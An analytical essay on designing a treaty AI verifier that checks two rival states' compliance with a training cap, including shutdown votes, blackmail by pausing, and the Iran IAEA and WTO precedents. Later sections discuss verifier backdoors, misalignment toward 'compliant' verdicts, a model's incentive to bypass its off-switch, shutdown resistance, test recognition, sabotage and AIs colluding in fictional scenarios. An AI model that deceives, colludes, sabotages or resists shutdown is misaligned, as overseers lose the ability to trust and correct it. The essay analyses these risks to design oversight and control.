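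Engineers from both parties and a neutral state should first check the equipment by examining the seals, testing the sensors against a known load on the chips, and matching the stored records to the hourly codes. They should also confirm that the model's weights are identical to the approved copy.

Even if its weights are unchanged, the model may no longer work, because a party may have used the pause to find a new disguise for forbidden training. The neutral keyholders' engineers could test for this by hiding simulated forbidden runs among ordinary records, without telling A or B which ones. Suppose they hide 60 and the model finds them all. A model that misses one run in twenty would do this less than 5% of the time, so the parties could be fairly confident that the real miss rate is lower. This result applies only to the kinds of disguise that the engineers thought to include.

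If the devices recorded throughout, the model then works through the backlog, oldest records first. Its verdicts on those months can count fully once it has passed the tests. Neither A nor B should vote on whether it has passed, since a state that expected a bad verdict could keep the verifier on probation indefinitely. Two of the three neutral keyholders should be enough to certify the result, and they should do so within a fixed period, such as 30 days.

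After a gap in the recording, inspectors should first count A's chips against the register and look for any that have moved, as nuclear inspectors would weigh uranium after a seal was lost. They should also test A's newest models to see whether any is more capable than its declared training could explain, and interview the staff who ran the data centres. B's satellite images and intelligence can show whether sites drew power when A says they were idle. If these checks find nothing, a large violation is less likely, but A may have kept a forbidden model off the machines that inspectors saw.

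The verifier should judge A normally from the day the inventory is complete, and leave the missing period marked "undetermined" unless somebody finds the records. It must not use A's good conduct after the restart as evidence about the gap, because a state that had just finished a forbidden run would also have reason to behave well when the monitors came back.

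## Limiting the use of a stop as blackmail

Suppose B offers to leave the verifier running if A drops its tariffs on steel. B is asking for a concession in return for something the treaty already guarantees. B can't order a permanent shutdown alone, because that takes three votes out of five, but it can still unplug the devices at its own sites, refuse visas to engineers or use up its emergency pauses.

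Demands about the agreement itself are harder to judge. If B threatens to pause the system unless engineers repair a fault, it is using the pause as the drafters intended. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns about members who hold a shared system hostage, but adds that some people might welcome that leverage if it made other states share the benefits of AI or accept stricter safety rules. A workable test is whether the treaty covers the subject of the demand, which rules out demands about tariffs.

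### What the threat is worth

Suppose A would lose 100 from an outage and B would lose 20, in any unit that lets them compare lost monitoring with lost trade. If A pays B *P* and the verifier stays on, A is 100 − *P* better off than in an outage, and B is 20 + *P* better off. Two states that bargain as equals would split the gain evenly, so 100 − *P* = 20 + *P*, and *P* is 40. The payment is always half the difference between their losses. Standby monitoring that cut A's loss to 40 would reduce the payment to (40 − 20)/2, or 10. If A's loss fell below 20, A could demand payment from B.

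This calculation assumes that each state knows the other's losses, that both are equally patient, that neither has other ways to apply pressure, and that one payment ends the dispute. It also assumes that B would stop the verifier if A refused to pay.

That last assumption is doubtful, because once A has refused to pay, B would lose 20 from an outage and gain nothing. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, conclude that a threat extracts no payment if the threatener would lose by carrying it out and cannot commit to it in advance. If B would gain from an outage, perhaps because it wants to cheat, its threat is credible, but A has little reason to pay, since B could take the money and stop the verifier anyway. In their model, if both know when their dealings will end, A pays nothing and B stops the verifier. If the dealings have no end, A may pay regularly while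 B keeps the verifier running because it expects further payments.

Shavell and Spier assume that the threatener can act only once. That fits a permanent shutdown, but B can repeat a pause. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004) let the threatener do harm a little at a time, or take a visible risk of causing it. They find that the threatener can then extract a steady stream of payments even if carrying out the threat hurts both sides. B would have nothing left to threaten if it destroyed the verifier, but halting its feeds for a day shows that it is serious and keeps the rest of the threat for later. If the halt costs B 1, a payment of 2 a month soon covers it.

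The result no longer holds if B can pause only a fixed number of times. B would gain nothing by using its last pause, because no payment could follow, so A would ignore a threat to use it. A could then ignore a threat to use the one before for the same reason, and so on back to the first.

Schwarz and Sonin also find that regular payments keep the peace better than one large payment, though they may fail if the states are averse to risk and each concession makes the threatener stronger. A should therefore never concede chips or exceptions to the cap, because these would shorten B's breakout time and increase A's loss from the next outage. The size of any payment is also limited, because it comes out of the same gain from restraint that has to cover the cost of monitoring in Gan's model.

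### Iran's recordings, 2021 to 2022

In February 2021 Iran openly threatened to destroy monitoring data. The United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. *Iran, IAEA Reach Monitoring Agreement* (Davenport, 2021) explains that Iran passed a law in December 2020 to make the United States lift the sanctions faster. The law required the government to end the extra monitoring it had accepted under the deal.

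Two days before that took effect, Rafael Grossi of the IAEA agreed a temporary arrangement in Tehran. The agency's cameras and instruments would continue recording for three months, but Iran would keep the recordings. Iran's atomic energy organisation said it would hand them over if the United States fully lifted the sanctions within that time, and erase them otherwise.

Iran had a stronger case than B in the tariff example, because the monitoring was part of a deal that promised Iran sanctions relief in return. But the IAEA, which lost access to the recordings, had no power over American sanctions.

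The threat to erase the recordings was weak, because erasing them would have destroyed what Iran was offering to trade. In May, with the sanctions still in place, Iran agreed to keep the data for another month. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), dated the day after that extension ended, records that Iran had not replied when Grossi wrote to ask whether the equipment would keep running. In practice, Iran kept the data and let inspectors service the equipment every three months for about another year.

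Even so, in June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj destroyed recordings and damaged some of the equipment. Iran did not allow replacement cameras until December, and the agency could not be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime.

On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran had warned that it would retaliate, according to BusinessLIVE's *IAEA warns of ‘fatal blow’ to nuclear deal as Iran removes cameras* (2022). In a letter dated the same day, Iran told the agency that equipment beyond what its basic safeguards agreement required would have to be removed. This covered 27 cameras, as well as instruments that measured uranium enrichment and the flow of heavy water. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reported that about 40 cameras required by the agreement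 stayed in place.

The IAEA could still hope to check Iran's declarations against the old recordings if it reinstalled the equipment within three to four weeks, according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). After that, it would need much stricter inspections. Grossi said a longer gap would be a "fatal blow" to efforts to restore the deal, the Arms Control Association reported.

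Iran did not get sanctions lifted, and nobody revived the deal. Removing some of the cameras was a more credible threat than erasing everything, because it did Iran less harm and left about 40 cameras it could threaten to remove next. This fits Schwarz and Sonin's argument about harm in small pieces. But it also reduced Iran's leverage, because the stored recordings became less useful to inspectors as the gap in monitoring grew, which left Iran with less to offer in return for sanctions relief.

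### The empty appeals court in Geneva

When one member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel decides the case and either side can appeal. Until December 2019, appeals went to a standing Appellate Body with seven seats, and three of its members heard each case. Filling a seat requires consensus among WTO members, so any one of them can block it. *United States Continues to Block New Appellate Body Members* (2019) reports that the United States had blocked reappointments since 2016 and rejected more than a dozen proposals to start filling vacancies. On 11 December 2019, the Appellate Body had only one member left, too few to hear a case.

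Much of South Centre's *Lights Go Out at the WTO's Appellate Body* (2019) covers the American complaints about the body. The United States objected that members finished appeals after their terms had expired and often missed the 90-day deadline for rulings. It also objected that they reviewed the meaning of countries' domestic laws, gave opinions that a case did not need, and expected panels to follow earlier rulings. Its most serious complaint was that they created obligations that governments had never accepted.

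The other governments spent 2019 trying to meet these objections. A draft decision of 28 November would have barred Appellate Body members from taking new appeals in the last 60 days of their terms and enforced the 90-day limit unless the parties agreed to extend it. It would also have ruled out appeals over the meaning of domestic law and declared that rulings set no precedent. The draft stated that the Appellate Body had "in some respects" not worked as intended. The United States wanted a plain statement that it had gone "astray", and rejected the draft on 9 December. The United States had also held up the whole WTO budget for several days, and it blocked most of the Appellate Body's money for 2020.

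The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, concluded that the United States had taken the WTO's Appellate Body hostage to extract wider reforms. The United States said that restating rules the body had already broken would not fix anything. Events since then suggest that no concession the other members could have made would have satisfied it. In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), USTR wanted governments to reflect on whether a reformed system was possible before they discussed one. On 24 November Colombia proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, now on behalf of 132 members, and the United States refused again (WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026)).

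The Appellate Body's shutdown also directly benefits the United States. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in February the United States appealed a ruling on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act. The WTO cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, and nobody can hear this one. Shavell and Spier's model covers a threatener that gains by carrying out its threat. The United States seems to have been in that position by 2019, so better concessions would probably not have saved the Appellate Body.

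Other WTO members built a substitute in 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members agree to send appeals to arbitrators, as existing WTO rules allow. By October 2025 it covered 58 WTO members and 59.5% of world trade, according to MLex's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO’s alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025). Barbados has since become the 60th member, as Nation News' *Barbados joins temporary mechanism designed to resolve trade disputes* reported. China and the European Union belong to the arrangement, but the United States does not, so countries in dispute with it still have nowhere to appeal.

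The parties to a multilateral treaty could replace a blocked verifier in the same way, leaving out the blocking state. If A and B are the only parties, A cannot build a substitute with authority over B's data centres. It can only improve its own means of monitoring B.

The verifier's staff should stay in their posts until the parties agree on successors, and the WTO case also shows why the treaty should contain this rule from the start. The Appellate Body had a similar rule that let members finish their appeals after their terms ended, but it had written the rule itself, and this became the leading American reason for blocking appointments.

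### What each defence costs

The bargaining formula gives a rough measure of the defences. The losses below are illustrations:

| Defence | A's loss in an outage | B's loss if it causes one | Payment B can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Standby monitoring | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Standby monitoring that B can jam | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Sealed records held in C | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| A deposit of 80 that B forfeits | 100 | 100 | 0 |
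| An outage that stops only the model | 30 | 6 | 12 |

Standby monitoring saves A 30 each time B would otherwise have made a successful threat, even if the verifier never stops, and 60 if it does stop. If B would have made one such threat a year for five years, A could spend up to 150 on standby monitoring and be no worse off. Too much of it, however, could let A make demands of its own. If A's loss from a stop fell to 10 while B's stayed at 20, A could demand 5 from B. Neutral satellites that supply both states with the same images would help keep their losses equal.

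In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a project to build superintelligence would need data centres so large that rivals could easily see them being built. Watching the construction would reveal no new secrets, so states could use satellites to find undeclared sites with little political difficulty. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many places.

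**A ban on interfering with national monitoring** protects that investment. If B can jam A's satellites on the day it stops the verifier, A's loss returns to 100 and B can again demand 40. Article XII of the ABM Treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's "national technical means" of verification, such as satellites, and from deliberate concealment that impeded them. An AI treaty should keep such a ban in force during every suspension and shutdown, when the parties need it most. One drawback is that each state must let a rival photograph its data centres, and the rival might use the pictures to choose targets. B could also jam a satellite and blame a technical failure. The ban would not protect A's informants, whom B could arrest under its own law.

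**Sealed data held by a third party** would have removed most of the force of Iran's threat. The IAEA's seals could have revealed an erasure but not prevented it, because the recordings were in Iran. If an encrypted copy is kept in C, B can delay A's access to the evidence but cannot destroy it. However, C could then make demands of its own, and B might refuse to record at all. The February 2021 arrangement had to comply with an Iranian law that kept the recordings from the agency, and if Grossi had insisted on a copy abroad, Iran might have switched the cameras off. The parties therefore need to agree on the foreign copy when they sign the treaty, before a dispute begins.

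**Making the state that stops the system lose as much as the other side** can bring the payment to zero. B could put down a deposit worth 80 and forfeit it to the verifier's budget if it caused a stop. But B would also forfeit it for stopping a faulty verifier, unless the neutral keyholders could return it. If B thinks there is a 70% chance that they will find its stop justified, it expects to lose 24 of the deposit, on top of the 20 that the outage costs it, so it will tolerate any fault that costs it less than 44. The deposit therefore prevents some blackmail but also deters some justified stops. Money may also mean little to a great power. A stronger version would make the state that stops the verifier switch off its own large training chips until monitoring resumes, but this would deter honest stops even more. A state willing to take risks may still not be deterred, since Schwarz and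 Sonin's threatener can extract payments when both sides stand to suffer badly.

A loses less in a partial outage, so it would pay less to avoid one. In the table, stopping only the model cuts the payment from 40 to 12. But it also cuts B's own loss from 20 to 6, so B is more likely to carry out the threat, and it can do so again. The annual limit on emergency pauses helps less than it seems to, because B can make the threat again each year when its allowance renews. The drafters could add a limit for the life of the treaty, which honest pauses would not count towards. B would lose the right to pause the model after, say, three pauses that the neutral keyholders found unjustified.

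### When breaking the agreement pays

None of these defences helps much if B would be better off without the agreement. Appendix B of *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets out a simple model of when that is so. Two rival states have agreed to limit AI, and each can keep to the agreement or secretly break it. Once one state detects a breach, it abandons the limits too and an open race begins. The model uses four values:

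- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state.
- Winning the race without a catastrophe is worth *W*.
- Losing the race, or a catastrophe that ruins both states, is worth 0. The chance of catastrophe in a race is *d*.
- The state that breaks the agreement first has a chance *p* of winning if there is no catastrophe.

Breaking the agreement first is therefore worth *W*(1 − *d*)*p* on average, and the other state gets *W*(1 − *d*)(1 − *p*). The agreement is stable if *W*(1 − *d*)*p* is less than 1, which means *p* is below 1/[*W*(1 − *d*)]. In the paper's main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so a state gains by breaking the agreement only if that gives it more than a 74% chance of winning.

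| Value of winning | Catastrophe 5% likely | Catastrophe 10% likely | Catastrophe one-third likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Stable if *p* is below 70% | Below 74% | Stable unless victory is certain |
| 2 | Below 53% | Below 56% | Below 75% |
| 3 | Below 35% | Below 37% | Below 50% |

Moving first should give a state at least an even chance of winning, so when winning is worth 3, the agreement is unstable in every column. The result depends heavily on how much governments want to win, which is hard to measure.

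The appendix also gives a level of danger above which nobody would break the agreement, even if sure of winning. The printed condition is *d* > 1/*W*, but the appendix's own inequality gives *d* > 1 − 1/*W*. The two thresholds are equal when *W* is 2, but when *W* is 3 the printed one is 33% and the correct one is 67%. With *W* at 3 and a 40% risk of catastrophe, the agreement would be stable under the printed condition, yet a state certain to beat its rival would get 3 × 0.6, or 1.8, by breaking it and only 1 by keeping it.

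Valuing defeat at 0 makes agreements look more stable than they are, as the paper admits, because most governments would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. Suppose that defeat is worth 0.3, winning is worth 1.5, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A first mover with a 70% chance of winning then expects 1.03, rather than the 0.95 it would expect if defeat were worth 0, so breaking the agreement becomes the better choice.

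An agreement can be stable in this sense and still leave room for blackmail. If defeat is again worth 0 and *p* is 70%, B would lose about 0.06 by ending the agreement and A would lose about 0.60. Under the bargaining formula, A would pay B 0.27, more than a quarter of what the agreement is worth to A. If *p* were 50%, both would lose the same amount and the payment would be zero. These figures somewhat overstate B's leverage, because a state that makes a threat gives up the advantage of surprise.

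Other models of the AI race start from different payoffs. Gan treats it as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country would most like to advance while its rival holds back, so only monitoring and a fast response can sustain a pause. Katzke and Futerman treat it as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to winning and races only if it expects the other to race. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two figures, which contradicts their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

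The model in Appendix B can produce either kind of race, depending on whether *W*(1 − *d*)*p* is above or below 1. The disagreement is therefore about facts, mainly how dangerous victory would be and how much a head start is worth. If Katzke and Futerman are right, B would hurt itself by stopping the verifier for good, and A can usually refuse B's demands. If Gan is right, B may actually prefer the outage, as the United States seems to at the WTO.

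### Whether an easy exit makes an agreement steadier

The hardware paper uses its model to compare two designs. In the first, chips prove that their owners are obeying the rules, but the owners can start breaking them at any time. In the second, the chips block forbidden work, and no state can lift the restriction alone. The paper judges that the first design would probably be more stable, even though either side can abandon it at once.

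If B catches A cheating under the stoppable design, it can free its own chips the same day, so A gains only a small head start and *p* stays near 50%. If A finds a way around the locks under the binding design, B's chips stay locked while B looks for a way to free them. Suppose *p* is 55% under the stoppable design and 85% under the binding one. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, cheating is worth 0.74 under the stoppable design and 1.15 under the binding one.

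That comparison assumes A has already broken the locks. If A tries and fails, and B always notices, the two might begin a race on even terms, which is worth 0.68 to A. A should then try only if it rates its chance of success above about 69%. If failed attempts go unnoticed, A risks nothing and should try whatever the odds. The binding design is therefore more stable if the locks are good and inspectors reliably spot tampering. According to the paper, chips would still need some inspection.

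The stoppable design depends on detecting violations quickly. The paper assumes that states could check compliance almost in real time, but the verifier in C gives verdicts monthly. In 30 days A's chips could do about ten times the capped amount of training. If that head start raised *p* from 55% to 80%, cheating would be worth 1.08 and the agreement would no longer be stable. A and B would need an alarm that reports suspicious activity within a day or so, even if the formal verdict takes longer. The paper also says that agreements based only on verification would become dangerous if a brief violation could give a state decisive power before others responded, though it adds that a state probably could not act that fast at present.

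The model does not account for mistakes. If either side can leave as soon as it believes the other is cheating, a false verdict can end the agreement even though neither state wanted to break it. With a 5% chance of such a collapse each year, the agreement has a 40% chance of ending by accident within ten years. Both states would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips, so the race could start suddenly. The paper notes that this danger might deter deliberate cheating, but it would not prevent an accident.

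The argument for an easy exit from the cap does not support letting one state stop the verifier. B can respond quickly only if it learns quickly that A has cheated. If A can switch the verifier off first, B learns of the cheating later, A's head start grows and *p* rises.

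## Making sure the verifier can be stopped

Neither A nor B should be able to stop the verifier alone, but the keyholders need to be able to stop it together. Giving them that right in a treaty is easier than making sure they can use it. They may not notice that anything is wrong, or may notice only after both states have come to depend on the verifier too heavily to switch it off.

### What could go wrong with it

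The model may make the same mistake repeatedly. If it wrongly reports a breach by A in 2% of months, A has about a 22% chance of at least one false accusation in a year. If A then installs new chips whose ordinary work looks like training, and the error rate rises to 30%, that chance rises to nearly 99%. Engineers could probably fix the fault during a pause, once the keyholders accepted that it was real.

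One party may have tampered with the model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that engineers may not find a subtle backdoor in a shared design once it is finished, and cites speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. It suggests that engineers from both sides justify every design choice to each other. This works less well for an AI model, because training sets the weights and no engineer can explain each one. A might learn of B's tampering only from a spy, and then hesitate to show the keyholders its proof because doing so could expose the spy.

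The model may also be misaligned, meaning that training gave it a goal its developers did not intend. If they rewarded it for verdicts that both states accepted, it might learn to avoid disputes instead of finding breaches. It might then return "compliant" whenever the evidence was at all unclear, which would probably please both governments.

The people who run the verifier can compromise it even when the model works correctly. The staff in C might choose which declared jobs the verifier re-runs, so B could bribe an engineer to pick only harmless jobs from B's sites. The commission would then have to replace the engineer rather than the model, and the verdicts on B would be worthless until it did.

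Finally, the verifier may become obsolete. If researchers learn to train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the verifier will still correctly certify that A and B are obeying the limit, but the limit will no longer protect anyone. No emergency would force the keyholders to act, so they might never do so.

### How it becomes impossible to stop

Drafters could accidentally create an unstoppable verifier, for example by giving every party a veto over shutdown and then admitting more parties. At the 20% refusal rate used earlier, a unanimity rule blocks 36% of necessary shutdowns with two states, 67% with five and 89% with ten.

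Dependence has a similar effect, even if the voting rule never changes. Suppose a faulty verifier would do 100 units of harm and an outage would do 10. The keyholders should then stop the verifier once they think a fault is more than 10% likely. Over the years, other treaties start to rely on its verdicts, and A and B save money by cutting their own analysts. If this raises the harm from an outage to 60 units, the keyholders should wait until they think a fault is more than 60% likely. Each decision would be sensible, but they would tolerate more and more evidence of a fault before stopping the verifier.

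Extra copies make the verifier harder to stop. Besides the sites in C and E, there may be test copies in A and B and archived versions that the commission keeps as evidence. If each location independently has a 95% chance of carrying out a shutdown order, the chance that all of them do is about 90% with two locations but only about 60% with ten. The commission should keep a register of copies and encrypt the weights so that they run only under a current licence. A verdict from an unlicensed copy should have no legal force, though B might still quote it.

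The hardest verifier to stop would be one that controlled chips or weapons. If large chips in A and B needed its permission to run, shutting it down would turn them all off, which neither government would want to order. If the chips could run freely whenever the verifier was off, a shutdown could start a race the same day. A verifier with weapons would be worse, because it would have to distinguish a lawful shutdown from an attack, and a mistake could make it fire on the people trying to switch it off.

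### The case for an enforcer that nobody can stop

Some people would see this permanence as the main attraction. War is costly, so rivals can nearly always find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. They may still fight because neither can bind itself to keep it. The political scientist James Fearon listed this commitment problem in 1995 as one of three reasons rational states might go to war.

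Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins, and A has a 70% chance of winning. A then expects 50 from a war and B expects 10, so both would prefer a settlement that gives A 70 and B 30. But suppose both expect B's AI to improve so much that A's chance of winning falls to 30% next year. B could then threaten war unless A accepted 30, and nothing would force B to keep a promise made today not to do so. A therefore does better by fighting now, when it can expect 50, even though both states would have preferred a permanent division of 70 to 30.

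Within a country, courts and police solve this problem by enforcing contracts. The American states solved it by creating a federal government that could bind them all. Rival great powers have never had an enforcer both could trust, partly because any enforcer would have been made up of people one side could bribe, threaten or replace.

An AI system might do better. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers what institutions could do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. An institution with AGI could store a detailed statement of its goals and use error correction to keep every copy identical. The AI's builders could test its behaviour in huge numbers of simulated crises. For a difficult decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, which would have had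 no time to drift from its goals. Rivals who disagreed about much could jointly design an AI that embodied their compromise and give it the military power to enforce that compromise.

For an enforcer like this, an off-switch is a defect. If B can turn it off next year, A has no more reason to trust the settlement than before. Without a switch, nobody can threaten a shutdown to demand tariff cuts, and there are no keyholders to bribe. The hardware paper gives another reason to want lasting rules. A state that is strong militarily but falling behind in AI may be tempted to use its army while it still has the advantage. Rules that no rival can later rewrite on its own would guarantee that state some say over AI and might persuade it to wait.

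This is a strong argument against letting either state stop the enforcer alone, but not against letting them stop it together or with neutral approval. A's promise becomes credible when A cannot escape it alone. The American states accepted a government that no single state could dissolve, but they kept a procedure for amending its constitution. If A must persuade two neutral keyholders to shut the enforcer down, B gets most of the protection that an unstoppable enforcer would offer.

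A might still capture those two keyholders. If the race then restarted and A won it within weeks, the harm from the false stop would be as permanent as the harm from a failed one. B can reduce that risk by preparing standby monitoring and helping to choose the keyholders, but it could do nothing about an armed enforcer that had gone wrong.

### Locking in a bad settlement

A settlement that nobody can undo keeps whatever flaws it had when it was signed. A and B would divide power according to their strength at the time, their leaders might put their own interests first, and other countries might have no say. Finnveden and colleagues think that AGI could keep an institution faithful to its goals for millions of years, and that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. They see a case for institutions that can be changed only through a few approved routes, such as democratic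 voting or moral reflection.

They also explain how an arrangement could become permanent even if nobody chose that at the start. Once the first agreement has set up the expensive parts, such as central enforcement and constant vetting of important AI systems, making it last ten times longer may cost little more. A verifier that began with a modest cap on training could grow in this way through a series of reasonable extensions.

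*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes the most dangerous kind of treaty AI. In one of its two endings, the United States and China arm themselves with AI-designed weapons, then make peace in 2029. They agree to replace their most advanced AI systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, programmed to help both countries flourish. The two existing systems design it together, and international monitors watch the Americans replace the old system on their chips. But both existing systems are misaligned and have already made a secret bargain, so Consensus-1 serves a compromise between those systems rather than between the two countries. By 2030 it no longer needs people and kills nearly all of them.

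The story shows how two rival checkers can fail together. Each government relied on advice from its own AI, and the two AIs had stopped being rivals. The scenario is fiction, and Consensus-1 could use a robot economy, while the verifier in C only issues verdicts. But A and B could repeat the mistake on a smaller scale if both checked the verifier with models closely related to it. Neutral keyholders should have some tests that do not depend on any AI system.

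The scenario also includes a more hopeful possibility, which depends on developers first learning to align very capable AI reliably. They could then bind it to a treaty as easily as to any other set of instructions. Once the AI ran most of the computing in both countries, it would help find hidden data centres, so a state that broke the treaty would be taking a serious risk.

Kokotajlo's team has since proposed a different deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe a decade of caution in which the countries work on alignment and keep the whole arrangement reversible. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

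**One state can block a security fix.** An agreement can also lock in an advantage that nobody negotiated. Suppose the chips in A and B accept new rules only when both states sign them, as in the hardware paper's scheme, and A secretly finds a flaw that lets it free its own chips from the rules. B discovers this and proposes an update to fix the flaw, but A refuses to sign. B's chips are then still restricted, while A's are not. The paper warns that B might take drastic action to avoid falling permanently behind, and that this possibility alone could make such agreements unacceptable to major states.

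The verifier in C could fail in much the same way because A and B must both approve a new version of the model. If A finds a disguise that the current version can't detect, it can veto an improved version and keep receiving verdicts of "compliant". B's best protection is the keyholders' power to shut down the old version. A shutdown would stop these verdicts, though it would not reveal what A had trained.

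The drafters could add a narrow exception to the double veto. If the neutral keyholders' engineers can demonstrate a disguise that fools the model, all three neutral keyholders acting together could install a repair. The exception is risky because a small change to a model can unexpectedly affect its other verdicts. The engineers should run the old and new versions on the same past records and send A and B a list of every verdict that changed.

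### The off-switch game

An AI system might have a reason to keep its off-switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) explores this idea with a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Its only goal is to do what is best for that person, but it is unsure whether the action would help, while the person knows.

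Suppose the action has value *U* and switching off has value 0. Acting at once is worth the average of *U*. If the robot waits, the person stops it whenever *U* is negative, so waiting is worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is better than both whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

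Suppose the verifier is about to report a breach by A, and the report has a 70% chance of being right. A correct report would benefit the parties as a whole by 10, and a wrong one would harm them by 20. Publishing at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1. Waiting for an impartial person who knows the truth has an expected value of 0.7 × 10, or 7, because that person would block a wrong report.

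With two rival principals, nobody who holds the switch is both impartial and fully informed. If A always stops a report against itself and B never does, the value of waiting depends on who decides. The last two rows below use the keyholders' error rates from the earlier voting example:

| Who decides whether to stop the report | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| An impartial person who knows the truth | 7.0 |
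| A alone | 0 |
| B alone | 1.0 |
| A, B and one neutral keyholder, two votes needed | 5.1 |
| A, B and three neutral keyholders, three votes needed | 6.2 |

If A alone holds the switch, waiting is worth less than publishing at once, so a verifier built to serve the treaty would have a reason to get around the switch even though its goals were what its designers intended. If B alone holds it, the switch changes nothing. Neutral keyholders restore most of the benefit of waiting, because their decision is evidence of whether the report is true.

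The incentive also disappears if the model becomes overconfident. With three neutral keyholders, waiting is the better choice only while the model's estimate of the chance that its report is right stays below about 98.5%. Above that, the keyholders' mistakes do more harm than their corrections prevent. A model that is wrongly certain would therefore have reason to ignore them when they most need to stop it. A misaligned model might give their judgement no weight at all. Researchers have found that some AI models resist being shut down.

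Rivals may also disagree about whether the machine needs to be stopped. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, another fictional scenario, American officials examine an AI called Agent-4 and order its developer to shut it down. Chinese experts study the published results with help from an AI that is secretly allied with Agent-4. Most remain uncertain but lean towards thinking Agent-4 is well aligned, and suspect that the Americans rejected it because it refused to serve American ambitions. China freezes its own copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, but Agent-4 has already sent other copies to computers around the world.

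A and B could easily reach the same impasse over a test of the verifier. The off-switch game gives designers a good reason to train models that remain uncertain and accept correction, but the treaty should not rely on that training, because the switch has to work even if the model is inclined to avoid shutdown.

### Whether anyone would notice

Testers might miss a misaligned verifier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice, but it listed among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

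In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

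If limited ability is the main source of safety, the commission should use the least capable model that can read the records well, and should treat every upgrade as a new risk. In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto or redact what they wrote, although it made no redactions. If a company in A supplies the verifier's model, B will want stronger terms, with neutral engineers having direct access to the model and logs and the right to publish without the company's permission.

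The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found that models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it normally would, but a good result is then much weaker evidence of its normal behaviour.

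Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that the model has hidden goals. A model without hidden goals always passes their test, and a model with them passes 20% of the time if it cannot recognise the test. If the model passes, the engineers should lower their estimate to about 2%. If a model with hidden goals would recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, they should lower it only to about 9.5%.

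Monitoring a model at work is becoming harder too. Developers often have a second AI read the model's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the research paper behind AISI's post, found that many of the properties this monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The trend varies by model. In earlier tests, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage about twice as often as the company's Opus 4.6, and was more likely to give answers that did not match its reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either.

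The verifier should be easier to test than these general-purpose models. It receives only records from data centres, so if engineers tested it with simulated forbidden runs after a restart, it would have few clues that it was being tested. These tests would be a good check for missed breaches, but they wouldn't reveal a hidden goal that affected verdicts only in a rare situation nobody had thought to simulate.

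### Keeping the switch usable

Testers may miss a fault, so the parties should limit how much harm the verifier can do before anyone finds the fault. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that an AI agent with more access can do more harm. If the verifier can only choose one of three verdicts for each of two states every month, its monthly output has nine possible values. That is about 3.2 bits of information a month, or 38 bits a year, which leaves very little room to leak secrets or manipulate officials.

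The keyholders would also want to know why the model had reached a verdict, but a long written explanation would give a persuasive model much more influence. The model could instead output the reference numbers of the records it relied on, and an ordinary program could display those records to human analysts.

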